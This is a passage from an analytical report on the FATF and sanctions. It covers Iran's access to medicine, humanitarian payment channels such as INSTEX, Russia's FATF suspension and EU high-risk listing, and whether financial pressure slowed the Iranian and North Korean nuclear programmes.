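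Human Rights Watch documented several refusals. In 2019 a foreign bank told its clients that raw materials for medicine "are not a medicine", although OFAC's guidance allowed the trade. A European company stopped selling Iran special dressings for epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic disease that blisters the skin, and wrote that its decision applied even to exempt business. More than 800 people in Iran have the disease, and a lawyer for a patients' charity said the local dressings often stick to the blisters. The Norwegian Refugee Council spent a year looking for a bank that would send donors' money to its projects for Afghan refugees in Iran.

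### Measured effects on medicine

Iran makes about 97 percent of the medicine it uses. But imported drugs account for roughly 30 percent of the market's value and include most treatments for rare diseases. A third of the medicines made in Iran also need imported materials. One would therefore expect sanctions to cause shortages of specialized drugs but leave common ones available.

*Impact of economic sanctions on access to noncommunicable diseases medicines* (Kheirandish, Varahrami and colleagues, 2018) used monthly national sales from 2008 to 2013 for 26 drugs or drug groups. It tested whether sales dropped suddenly or began to decline after sanctions hit Iran's banking system in 2011 and its central bank in 2012. Availability fell significantly for 13 of the 26. Nine of these were cancer drugs, and six came only from abroad. Availability of insulin and metformin, the most common diabetes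 treatments, did not decline.

Testing so many drugs will produce a few false positives by chance, but 13 is too many to attribute to chance. A bigger weakness is that the study had no comparison country, so it cannot separate the effects of the banks' refusals from those of the rial's collapse in the same months.

Smaller studies report similar effects. *The Impact of the Sanctions Made Against Iran* surveyed 40 pharmacies in Tehran in the summers of 2012 and 2013. The share that stocked every essential asthma medicine fell from 60 percent to 28 percent, though several imported ones were already scarce in the first survey. *Addressing the impact of economic sanctions on Iranian drug shortages* reports that the weak currency raised drug prices by 30 to 40 percent, and cites an estimate that pharmaceutical imports fell by 30 percent.

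After US sanctions returned in 2018, Iranian researchers surveyed 242 epilepsy patients. Human Rights Watch reports that 72 percent of those on imported drugs had significant difficulty getting them, compared with 30 percent of those on domestic drugs. The comparison is useful because both groups faced the same inflation, although a falling currency raises import prices most.

In 2018, the EU sold Iran $807 million of medicine, only about 5 percent less than in earlier years, and $150 million of medical supplies, down by about a fifth. The last American sanctions did not return until November, so these figures miss most of their effect. Human Rights Watch found no acute nationwide shortage of medicine in 2019. It could not visit Iran, and none of the 27 medical companies it wrote to gave it any information, so it relied on interviews, documents and published statistics.

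*The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann 2023), a review sponsored by the World Health Organization, covers the wider evidence. It found 31 studies of low- and middle-income countries that estimated an effect of sanctions, and set aside four over doubtful data, including surveys that critics had alleged were fraudulent. Of the remaining 27 studies, 21 consistently found harm, but nearly all had serious methodological weaknesses. Sanctions therefore very likely reduced Iranians' access to some medicines, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

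### American sanctions, the FATF listing or mismanagement?

The timing points to American sanctions rather than the FATF. The FATF first called for countermeasures in 2009, but the declines that Kheirandish and colleagues measured followed the banking sanctions of 2011 and 2012. Banks also left Iran in 2018 and 2019, while the FATF's countermeasures were suspended. Iran's foreign minister published letters from four medical suppliers that were ending their business there. One of them, the French company Roquette, blamed the American announcement and the risk to its operations in the United States. The minister obviously chose letters that suited him, but the suppliers had no reason to invent that motive.

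The FATF listing was probably a secondary obstacle to humanitarian trade. A bank that wants to use the exemption has to know who owns an Iranian importer, and the customer checks in Iran's action plan would make that information easier to trust. Human Rights Watch urged Iran to adopt the FATF's reforms for this reason, and Cullis and Handjani count Iran's failure to do so among its self-inflicted problems.

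Iran's currency policy did more damage. In August 2019 an importer of medicine could buy a dollar for 42,000 rials when the market price was 116,000, so anyone who resold these dollars nearly tripled their money. Over the year to April 2019 the central bank allocated about $3.2 billion at the cheap rate to medical and pharmaceutical firms. Iranian newspapers reported that well-connected businesses were misusing subsidized currency. *Challenge of Politico-Economic Sanctions on Pharmaceutical Procurement in Iran* also lists smuggling of medicine out of the country among the problems, as one would expect if the subsidy makes drugs cheaper in Iran than in neighboring countries.

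But the subsidy was partly a response to sanctions, which had cut Iran's oil income and helped push down the rial. No exemption can fix that loss of income, so even if every bank had accepted every medicine payment, Iran would have had fewer euros to pay with.

### INSTEX

Britain, France and Germany set up INSTEX, a state-owned company, in January 2019 to let Europeans trade with Iran without moving money into or out of the country. Seven other European governments later became shareholders. If a French company sold €500,000 of medicine to an Iranian importer, and a German grocer owed an Iranian exporter €500,000 for pistachios, INSTEX would arrange for the grocer to pay the French company. Its Iranian counterpart would arrange for the medicine importer to pay the pistachio exporter in rials. The two payments would settle both debts without any European bank having to accept money from Iran.

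INSTEX completed one transaction, a March 2020 sale of blood-treatment medicine worth around €500,000, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. In 2018, the EU exported about that value of medicine to Iran every six hours. The shareholders voted to close the company on 9 March 2023.

Iran and the European governments blamed each other for the liquidation of INSTEX. In the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Britain, France and Germany said that Iran had blocked every later proposal for political reasons. According to Financial Tribune, an Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans had never put any funds or long-term credit into the company.

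Both complaints seem fair. INSTEX could not settle trades without its Iranian counterpart, so Iran's lack of cooperation explains why there was one transaction instead of dozens. But INSTEX could not have grown very large even with Iran's full support. After Europe stopped buying Iranian oil in May 2019, its remaining imports from Iran, such as pistachios, were worth far less than the medicine and other goods it sold there, and INSTEX would have needed euros from European governments to cover the difference.

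INSTEX also complicated the checks. As Mallard and colleagues point out, the French company's bank would have to investigate the pistachio exporter as well as the medicine importer. The United States never promised not to act against INSTEX or its users.

### The Swiss channel and American assurances

Switzerland sought American approval rather than trying to work around the sanctions. The Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect* (2020) announced a trial payment of about €2.3 million for medicines in January 2020. The Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement opened fully on 27 February. Exporters disclosed the details of their sales, and the US Treasury assured the participating bank that the bank could process the payments.

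The Swiss authorities confirmed the first regular transaction that July but would not give its value, according to Swissinfo. The law firm MME (2020) noted that the arrangement admitted only a limited number of Swiss banks and companies, and that the Iranian buyers had to pass vetting. Iran also had to get usable money to Switzerland, which was difficult while it could not access most of its foreign reserves.

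The United States offered foreign banks something similar in late 2019. A bank that followed OFAC's new "humanitarian mechanism" could ask for a comfort letter, a written assurance that the transaction the bank described wouldn't lead to penalties. In return, the bank had to investigate its customers' customers and hand over monthly account statements. The Treasury wanted to prevent Iran from diverting the money to missiles or terrorism, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. Mallard and colleagues thought the demands were too intrusive and time-consuming for the mechanism to work on a large scale, since OFAC already took more than a year to process some American applications.

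In February 2020, according to Crisis Group, the Treasury also licensed some humanitarian trade involving Iran's central bank. This undid part of the damage from the terrorism sanctions imposed five months earlier. South Korea used the license that May to send Iran about $500,000 worth of medicine for a hereditary disease.

### The money in Qatar

The largest sum came from a prisoner exchange in September 2023, when the United States allowed about $6 billion of Iranian oil earnings to move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar. Iran could spend the money only on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods, and American officials would oversee the purchases. Unlike earlier channels, this one had enough money, nearly twice what Iran's central bank had allocated to medical imports in the year to April 2019.

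A few weeks later Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel. The United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money, and American officials said that Iran had not spent any of it. Unlike the other channels, which had stayed small because banks were afraid or funds were short, this one failed because its American sponsors could close it whenever they found it politically necessary.

### After the return of UN sanctions and the 2026 war

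The UN sanctions that returned in September 2025 do not ban food or medicine, but they give banks more names to check. Until then, European banks that handled medicine payments mainly feared US sanctions. The return of the UN sanctions led the EU to freeze the assets of Iran's central bank again, so a European bank now also needs an exemption under EU law before it can handle the central bank's money. Switzerland, which hosts the one humanitarian trade channel that had US backing, banned more exports to Iran and froze the assets of eight more Iranian companies in March 2026, according to Global Trade Alert's *Switzerland* (2026).

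The 2026 war worsened Iran's shortage of money because the American naval blockade disrupted its oil exports. The studies of medicine supplies described above all use data from before 2020, so they can't show how much worse the medicine shortages have become. War also disrupts ports, factories and shipping insurance, which will make it hard for later researchers to isolate the effect of the banks' withdrawal.

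### How the FATF responded

The FATF's 2025 guidance on financial inclusion states that wholesale de-risking is contrary to the risk-based approach, according to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society* (2025). The FATF also adopted a procedure for complaints about the unintended effects of its standards on non-profit organizations. Two parties have to start a complaint against a member country. At least one must be a FATF member, and the other can be a second member, a member of a regional partner body, the IMF or the World Bank. Charities cannot file complaints themselves, and the procedure does not cover drug companies that banks have turned away.

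In its June 2026 blacklist, the FATF tells countries that payments to Iran for humanitarian aid, food and health supplies should be "appropriately handled on a risk basis", considering the risk that they finance terrorism or proliferation. This wording is weaker than the guidance and the FATF's instruction not to disrupt or discourage aid to Myanmar, and a cautious bank can read it as permission to refuse such payments.

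In June 2026 the FATF also changed Recommendation 6, which covers asset freezes against terrorists. Countries must now apply an exemption that the UN Security Council created in December 2022 with Resolution 2664. It allows UN agencies, many charities and their partners to deliver aid and meet basic human needs without breaching a UN asset freeze, even if some money reaches a listed person. The exemption was due to expire after two years for the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, but Resolution 2761 made it permanent. The new standard also covers Resolution 2615, an earlier exemption for Afghanistan, as The Statesman's *FATF revises terror-funding sanctions rules, brings humanitarian exemptions into focus* reported.

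FATF announced no equivalent change to Recommendation 7. Governments must still respect the humanitarian exemption when they freeze Iranian or North Korean assets, because Resolution 2664 applies to UN asset freezes generally. But assessors grade countries against the FATF's own text, so a government that blocks aid in the name of Recommendation 7 is less likely to be marked down for it. Adding similar wording to Recommendation 7 would fix this and should be uncontroversial, because the Security Council has already agreed to the exemption.

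The UN exemption would do little for the German company in the example, because it protects aid organizations, while most of Iran's medicine comes through ordinary commercial sales. It also applies only to UN lists, not American ones.

### Could better guidance bring the banks back?

Mallard and colleagues argue that banks can't fix this problem alone. Governments have made private firms responsible for deciding which payments are lawful, but will not share the blame when a firm gets one wrong, so banks will refuse too many payments however carefully regulators explain the rules. The FATF's guidance instead treats de-risking as a misuse of its standards that regulators can correct.

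Some refusals are mistakes. The bank that thought raw materials did not count as medicine had misread OFAC's rules, and a clear answer from OFAC might have changed its decision. But banks still refused the Norwegian Refugee Council's transfers after it spent hundreds of thousands of euros on legal advice to show them that the transfers were lawful. The maker of the dressings knew about the exemption and chose not to use it.

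Banks do accept Iranian payments when refusing becomes riskier or accepting becomes safer. A sanctions lawyer in Britain told Human Rights Watch that banks often processed a client's Iranian payment once she threatened to sue. In the Swiss channel, a bank accepted payments after the US Treasury had approved them in writing. Both cases count against the idea that private firms will always over-comply, but neither involved guidance of the kind the FATF publishes.

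The critics are therefore mostly right about guidance, though over-compliance is not inevitable. A government that wants medicine to get through has to promise banks in advance that it won't punish honest mistakes, and keep that promise when relations with Iran get worse. But this protection would also cover some payments that reach the Revolutionary Guards. That risk seems worth taking for medicine, because it has little military value and vetted suppliers can ship it directly to hospitals and established distributors.

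## Russia's suspension and the limits of listing by consensus

The FATF suspended Russia's membership a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it has never agreed to Ukraine's requests to blacklist Russia. It lists countries by consensus, and a handful of large members object. Iran and North Korea, which both trade with Russia, have too few supporters in the FATF to stay off the blacklist. With no FATF listing of Russia, the European Commission put it on the EU's own high-risk list in December 2025.

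### What suspension changed

The FATF reduced Russia's role in stages. In June 2022 it barred Russia from leadership posts, from decisions on standards, evaluations and membership, and from supplying assessors. In October it excluded Russia from its project teams. On 24 February 2023, the first anniversary of the invasion, it suspended Russia's membership, the first time it had suspended any member.

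In the notice suspending Russia, which FATF (2024) reissued a year later with a new warning, FATF said the war in Ukraine ran counter to its core principles and grossly violated members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect. It also expressed concern about reported arms trade between Russia and countries under UN sanctions, and about cyberattacks from Russia. These grounds had little to do with Russian banking law, and FATF did not name any Recommendation that Russia had failed to meet.

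Suspension bars Russia from FATF meetings and from any say in policy, but Russia must still apply the standards and pay its dues. It also keeps full rights in the Eurasian Group (EAG), the FATF's regional partner body, whose members include China and India. The EAG's secretariat attended the plenary that suspended Russia. The EAG's *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 22-24 February 2023* (2023) reported the decision in one line, with a link to the response from Russia's financial intelligence unit.

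Russia still behaves as though the FATF matters. The Bank of Russia posted the FATF's June 2026 blacklist on its website four days after the FATF issued it. In November 2026 the bank's deputy governor, Olga Polyakova, told a parliamentary committee that the bank was preparing very seriously for an FATF evaluation in 2028, according to ПРАЙМ's *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). She said trade with friendly countries depended on it.

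The suspension does not impose new duties on foreign banks. The FATF asks countries to stay vigilant about risks from Russia but, unlike with Myanmar, does not ask for enhanced due diligence.

### Ukraine's case for blacklisting

Ukraine first asked the FATF to blacklist Russia in April 2022. Ukraine belongs to MONEYVAL but not to the FATF, so a FATF member or a regional body has to make the formal nomination. Polyakova said Russia had faced 14 nominations for the lists. The FATF held 14 plenaries between June 2022 and October 2026, so Ukraine and its supporters have probably tried to get Russia listed at every one.

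The most detailed account of the argument comes from a confidential dossier for the October 2024 plenary. Politico obtained it, and RBC-Ukraine's *FATF to consider Ukraine's request to blacklist Russia* summarized its main points:

- Russia had close financial and military ties with North Korea and Iran.
- It financed the Wagner Group, a private army, and associated illegal activities.
- Telegram channels and cryptocurrency helped Russia finance terrorism.
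- They also helped it launder money from goods stolen in Ukraine, from grain to minerals.

Of these arguments, the one about Russia's tie with North Korea fits the FATF's standards best. North Korean banks allegedly got accounts in South Ossetia with Russian help, which would breach UN sanctions covered by Recommendation 7. The other arguments fit less well because the UN has not listed Wagner, and evasion of American and European sanctions falls outside Recommendation 7.

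FATF shares some of Ukraine's concerns. In February 2024 it warned of proliferation-financing risks and of Russia's growing financial links with countries under countermeasures, which can only mean Iran and North Korea. Russia has since vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea and rejected the return of UN sanctions on Iran.

In October 2024 China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa rejected the request, according to a Reuters report reposted in Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). Two of Reuters' sources said Brazil also rejected it. One source said the FATF had only postponed the proposal to gather more evidence. The FATF declined to comment, so this account of who objected relies on anonymous delegates and officials.

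Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (2024) noted that the plenary coincided with a summit of the BRICS group of large emerging economies in Kazan, Russia. The summit may have made it more awkward to side with Ukraine that week, but it can't be the main reason Russia wasn't listed, because the FATF had also refused a year earlier, as Mind.ua's *FATF has once again ignored Ukraine's demand* reported, and it has not listed Russia at any plenary since.

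Ukraine accuses Russia of buying or extorting this support. In *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia* (2023), Ukraine's Ministry of Finance alleged that Russia had threatened to change commercial and defense agreements with India, appealed to China and Saudi Arabia to protect their trade, and pressed African governments to accept it as an observer in their regional body. Some of this is plausible, but these governments had their own reasons to object. China and India became the largest buyers of Russian oil after 2022, and blacklisting Russia would make it harder for their importers to pay.

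Russia treats each FATF refusal to list it as a finding in its favor. The Russian state news agency TASS reported in *FATF avoids putting Russia on its penalty lists* in October 2024 that the FATF had found "no objective reasons" to blacklist the country. The FATF published no such finding, and its members' failure to agree on a listing does not clear Russia.

The October 2026 plenary left Russia's status unchanged, ПРАЙМ reported. Kyiv Post's *EU Flags Russia as High-Risk for Money Laundering, Terror Finance* describes Kyiv as pushing to put Russia on the grey list, a smaller step that would also need consensus.

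### How many objectors it takes

The FATF doesn't hold formal votes, although news reports often describe members as voting against Russia. A single member can in principle block a listing, but in practice one or two objectors usually give way, while three or four can stop a proposal. Much depends on the president, who chairs the meeting and has what Rae (2023), in *Test of Kumar's FATF presidency as Ukraine demands Russia 'blacklisted'*, calls major discretionary powers.

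Three or four is a small number in a body that has 39 members without Russia, and the four countries that Reuters named make up about a tenth of that membership. Russia can't object on its own behalf, but it doesn't need to if those countries object.

The number of objectors is only a rough guide, because delegates would find it much harder to override the United States or China than a smaller member. The plenary also needs consensus to take a country off the grey list, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains, and the same applies to the blacklist. The consensus rule therefore favors a country's existing status, which helps Russia and hurts Iran.

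### Why objections to listing Pakistan gave way

Pakistan also had powerful allies, but the FATF put it on the grey list in June 2018. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the listing that February over terrorist financing. According to press reports at the time, China, Turkey and the Gulf Co-operation Council, which represented Saudi Arabia, objected at first, and Pakistan's foreign minister announced a three-month reprieve. The United States then insisted on a second discussion. Saudi Arabia and China dropped their objections, and Turkey could not block the listing alone.

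The two countries that changed their minds, China and Saudi Arabia, gained standing in the FATF soon afterward. The plenary chose a Chinese official as its next vice-president the same week, and Saudi Arabia became a full member in 2019. This shows that the sponsors had something to offer, but it does not prove a bargain.

FATF presidents deny that politics matters in such cases. In October 2021 Marcus Pleyer told reporters that the FATF was "a technical body" and that no single country had decided to keep Pakistan on the list, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Three months earlier India's foreign minister had claimed credit for keeping it there. Both accounts were partly right. Pakistan had failed to stop UN-listed militant groups from raising money, but a country with the same failings and three reliable supporters in the FATF would probably have stayed off the list.

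The sponsors of Pakistan's grey-listing had an easier task than Ukraine has with Russia. They asked only to return Pakistan to a list it had been on before, which would do very little harm to China and Saudi Arabia. Ukraine wants the FATF to treat Russia as it treats Iran, and Russia's defenders buy Russian oil or weapons, so changing their minds would take a much larger concession.

### The EU's own list

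Governments that can't get the FATF to list a country can still act on their own, as Recommendation 19 allows. The European Commission keeps a list of high-risk countries, and banks in the EU must apply enhanced due diligence to business involving those countries. The Commission drafts changes to the list, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object.

The EU list normally follows the FATF's. In June 2025, for example, the Commission added ten countries that had agreed on action plans with the FATF. The Commission tried to be more independent in February 2019, when it proposed a list that included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and the EU's member governments unanimously rejected the list. Evidently, a smaller group without a consensus rule can also back away from confronting powerful states.

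With Russia the Commission succeeded. In July 2025 it bound itself to assess, by the end of the year, any country that the FATF had suspended but not listed. Only Russia fit that description. The act that followed, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025), created a new category for such countries and put Russia in it. It gave three reasons:

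1. Russia's financial intelligence unit lacks independence because it answers directly to the president, and Russia has restricted cooperation with "unfriendly countries", including many EU members.
2. Recent reforms have made it harder to find out who really owns Russian companies.
3. Russia does not regulate cryptocurrency businesses to FATF standards.

Mutual evaluations assess weaknesses like these, but not the grounds on which the FATF suspended Russia. The point about cryptocurrency is solid, since the FATF's 2026 survey lists Russia among the countries that have yet to enact the travel rule. The complaint about independence is weaker, because the Russian unit has answered to the president since 2012 and Russia still did well in its 2019 evaluation. According to Polyakova, it ranked among the five best countries. The Commission also called its analysis preliminary, whereas a FATF team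 spends more than a year on an evaluation and visits the country.

The Commission described Russia's cooperation with North Korea as creating an "acute proliferation financing risk" but could not use that risk as a ground for listing. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive provides no legal basis for acting against proliferation financing, and the regulation that will provide one does not apply until July 2027. The EU therefore listed Russia out of concern about proliferation but without applying a proliferation criterion, much as the FATF did with Iran.

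| Measure | Who decides | What it asks of banks | Russia's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF suspension | FATF plenary | Nothing specific | Suspended since February 2023 |
| FATF grey list | FATF plenary, by consensus | No enhanced due diligence, though some national laws add it | Not listed |
| FATF blacklist | FATF plenary, by consensus | Enhanced due diligence, and countermeasures in the worst cases | Not listed |
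| EU high-risk list | European Commission, unless Parliament or member governments object | Enhanced due diligence across the EU | Listed by an act of December 2025 |

The listing took effect in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *EU Commission Adds Russia to Money Laundering High-Risk List* (2025) reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, called it a key step toward stricter checks on Russian entities. Daily News' *Європейські банки позбуваються російських клієнтів* (2026), a brief item on a Ukrainian site, reports that by October European banks were increasingly blocking the accounts of people with Russian passports, but it gives little evidence. If the report is right, some banks are again dropping a whole class of customers, many of whom may have lived in Europe for years.

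The listing probably does much less to hinder payments for weapons. EU sanctions had already cut off many of Russia's largest banks, so European banks were wary of Russian business anyway. Russia can pay suppliers through China, India or the Gulf, where banks have no duty to follow the EU's list.

### Does consensus weaken the lists or hold them together?

Critics can argue that the consensus rule makes the FATF's claim to be technical untrue. FATF President Elisa de Anda Madrazo defended that claim in February 2025, when a reporter asked why Russia was not on the blacklist. She replied that suspension and listing were independent processes, and that listing followed from deficiencies in a country's financial system (O'Donoghue, 2025, *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*). But a country must also lack defenders to be listed. The FATF has never put a permanent member of the Security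 Council on either of its current lists. Its referral tests also help large countries, because a country can leave a whole profession, such as lawyers, unregulated and still have far fewer than 15 poor ratings.

Turkey and South Africa were on the grey list in October 2023 even though both belong to the FATF and the G20. The criticism therefore goes too far if it suggests that only weak or friendless countries are ever listed. Russia's 2019 evaluation also gave the FATF no technical reason to list the country, and much of what Ukraine alleges concerns how Russia wages war.

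The argument for consensus is that governments are more likely to enforce a listing they agreed to. Banks in China and India apply enhanced due diligence to Iran partly because their own governments agreed to the call and wrote it into their rules. If the FATF listed Russia by majority vote, British banks would have to comply at once, but they already avoid most Russian business. China and India would probably refuse to apply a listing they had opposed, and their banks handle much of the trade that Ukraine wants to stop. The two governments might then ignore the calls on Iran and North Korea as well.

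Polyakova's testimony supports this defense. Although the FATF suspended Russia, Russia is preparing for an FATF evaluation because its friendly trading partners take the results seriously. Those partners would have less reason to do so if they saw the FATF as a Western sanctions committee.

On balance, the consensus rule is probably worth keeping, because a contested listing of Russia would gain little and could weaken the listings of Iran and North Korea, the two that matter most for nonproliferation. But the rule has serious drawbacks. The agreement it protects is often shallow, since North Korean bankers work in Russia and apparently in China, and the FATF can't list a country that helps Iran or North Korea if three or four members are willing to defend it.

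The 2028 evaluation will test the FATF's claim to be a technical body better than Ukraine's requests have. If the assessors confirm what the Commission found and give Russia enough poor ratings, Russia will automatically be referred to the review group. The plenary would still need consensus to list Russia, but China and India would have to defend Russia against the FATF's own assessors instead of against Ukraine.

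## Whether financial measures slowed the Iranian and North Korean weapons programmes

Financial pressure did not stop the Iranian or North Korean nuclear programs. It may have slowed them or made them more expensive, and it probably helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, when the UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and about 19,000 seven years later. North Korea exploded its first nuclear device a year after the US Treasury acted against Banco Delta Asia, and its sixth in 2017.

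### Four possible effects

Financial pressure could affect weapons programmes in four ways, each of which would leave different evidence. It could leave a government with less money for weapons, raise the cost of imported parts, persuade leaders to limit an existing programme, or deter other governments from starting one.

| Effect | Evidence that would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
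| Less revenue | Weapons work slows or stops after income falls | A government can protect its weapons budget and cut everything else |
| Costlier procurement | Buyers pay above the market price, wait longer or accept worse parts | Export controls and customs seizures do the same |
| A changed decision | Leaders limit the program and ask for financial relief in return | They may have wanted a deal anyway, or already have what they need |
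| Deterrence of other states | A government drops its plans, and its private records mention the likely penalties | Alliances and treaties also discourage it |

Loss of revenue is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest evidence of an effect on weapons programs, because a nuclear program can be cheap compared with a state's other spending. In 2022 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean government think tank, estimated that North Korea had spent $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion on nuclear development over about half a century. Such estimates are very rough, and this one excludes missiles. Still, the hackers who took $6.36 billion from Binance in October 2026 kept about $2.4 billion after the freezes, which is more than the top of that range.

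### Why the FATF's share is hard to isolate

Iran's income fell most sharply in 2012, when the EU stopped buying Iranian oil, the United States threatened the banks of other buyers, and SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks from its payment messages. The FATF had been calling for countermeasures for three years by then, without a comparable drop in income. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, and assassins killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012. If enrichment went more slowly than Iran planned in those years, sabotage, assassinations and financial restrictions are all possible reasons.

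The FATF suspended countermeasures against Iran from June 2016 to February 2020, but its influence is hard to isolate because other events overlapped with both ends of the suspension. The suspension began five months after the nuclear deal had ended much heavier sanctions. Countermeasures returned in full two days after Iran announced its first coronavirus cases and seven weeks after the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Iran had already said in January 2020 that it would no longer observe any limit on its centrifuges, so the FATF's decision to restore countermeasures cannot have prompted that step.

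No such comparison is possible for North Korea, because the FATF has never suspended its countermeasures there. The UN also imposed its toughest financial rules alongside other measures. The Heritage Foundation notes that Resolution 2270 required countries to inspect all North Korean cargo, not just suspicious shipments. If a missile part failed to arrive after March 2016, customs inspections may have stopped it rather than financial restrictions.

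Purchasing records could settle part of this question. A record showing that a centrifuge supplier cancelled an order because its bank rejected the payment, and why the bank rejected it, would be better evidence than any national statistic, but very few such records are public.

### Iran's centrifuges and the 2015 deal

| Date | Iran's nuclear program | Financial and trade measures |
|---|---|---|
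| April 2006 | Enriches uranium to 3.5 percent with 164 centrifuges | The UN orders asset freezes in December |
| Late 2007 | About 3,000 centrifuges running | First FATF warning, in October |
| February 2009 | About 5,500 installed | FATF calls for countermeasures |
| February 2010 | Starts enriching to nearly 20 percent | New UN sanctions in June; in July a US law threatens the American accounts of banks that serve blacklisted Iranian ones |
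| November 2011 | About 8,000 installed at Natanz, the main plant | US sanctions on the central bank follow, then the SWIFT cutoff and the EU oil embargo in 2012 |
| November 2013 | About 19,000 installed, roughly half of them running | An interim deal releases some of Iran's oil money |
| January 2016 | About 5,000 running, with the stockpile capped at 300 kg of low-enriched material | Most nuclear-related sanctions end |
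| April 2021 | Starts enriching to 60 percent | US sanctions back since 2018, full countermeasures since 2020 |
| June 2025 | 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent | The same |

The number of centrifuges installed in Iran more than tripled between the first call for countermeasures and the interim deal. Javad Zarif, Iran's negotiator, often cited this growth as proof that sanctions had failed. But nearly all the machines were IR-1s, an unreliable design from the 1970s. By late 2013 Iran had installed only about 1,000 of a better model and was not enriching with them. Advanced centrifuges need special steel or carbon fiber, which Iran struggled to buy. A UN panel of experts reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing Iran's purchases of some critical items, although enrichment continued.

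Iran's programme was probably less capable than it would have been in an open market, and export controls likely account for most of the difference. A supplier who couldn't get paid through an ordinary bank had another reason to refuse an Iranian order, but a supplier of carbon fibre usually needed an export licence first.

The decision to enrich uranium is separate from the decision to build a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to an Associated Press report in Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026). The program therefore stopped three years before the first UN asset freeze and four years before the first FATF warning. The American invasion of Iraq and the exposure of Iran's secret plants are much more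 likely explanations for the halt than financial measures.

There is a stronger case that financial pressure helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, and the rial lost well over half its value in 2012. Banking restrictions made this worse by trapping much of the remaining oil income in foreign accounts. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted. His election can't fully explain the deal, because secret talks with the United States had begun in Oman the year before, under a predecessor who was far more hostile to compromise.

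The United States also compromised by dropping its demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, and without that concession there would probably have been no 2015 deal. In 2005, under much less pressure, Iran had offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges, fewer than the deal later let it run. The deal was stricter in other ways, with more inspections and a cap on the stockpile. But a skeptic could reasonably argue that ten years of sanctions mostly regained an opportunity Western governments had turned down.

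### From the American withdrawal to the 2026 war

In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. American sanctions then cut Iran's oil exports further than earlier sanctions had. Iran kept to the limits for about a year and then broke them one at a time. It began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

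Pressure on Iran's banks and oil was severe in both 2012 and 2019, yet Iran accepted limits after the first episode and abandoned them after the second. The main difference was what it could expect in return. Six powers were offering relief in 2013, whereas in 2019 the United States was demanding concessions just after withdrawing the relief Iran had received for accepting limits. These are only two episodes, with different presidents on both sides, but they suggest that financial pressure changes a nuclear decision only if the target believes the pressure will stop once it complies.

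The 440.9 kg figure is the IAEA's estimate for 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, has said the material could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much exists or where it is.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the June 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Another plant, at Isfahan, may have survived. Iran declared it just before the bombing, but inspectors have never seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material. Attacks in the war that began on 28 February 2026 also hit nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News'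 *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

By mid-November 2026 the only Iranian facility that inspectors had visited since June 2025 was the Bushehr power reactor. Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening more attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Without inspections of the enrichment sites, nobody can use enrichment since June 2025 to judge whether the return of UN sanctions or the FATF's longer list of countermeasures slowed the programme. Twelve days of bombing did far more damage to Iran's centrifuges than eighteen years of financial measures had done, but it also left inspectors unable to monitor the stockpile.

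### The defense ministry's 5,000 agencies

Iran's payment methods are better documented for missile and drone purchases. *Iran’s hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware past the US* (Finch, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in October 2026 and conducted with the risk consultancy 240 Analytics, used thousands of Iranian bank and government records, corporate filings and import data. It identified more than 5,000 agencies whose names begin with MOD, for Ministry of Defense, followed by a number. The network had imported at least $2 billion of hardware, explosives and heavy trucks since January 2025, despite sanctions and an American naval blockade.

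All the agencies list the defense ministry's address in Tehran and the same founding date, 11 February 1979, the day the revolution triumphed, although most actually date from 2013. Some have ties to the Revolutionary Guards or to *bonyads*, business conglomerates that Iran's elite controls. Phone numbers registered to 91 of the agencies appear in Bank Sepah's records of Revolutionary Guards personnel. Finch and colleagues found no evidence that any Western government had sanctioned any of the numbered agencies in the documents.

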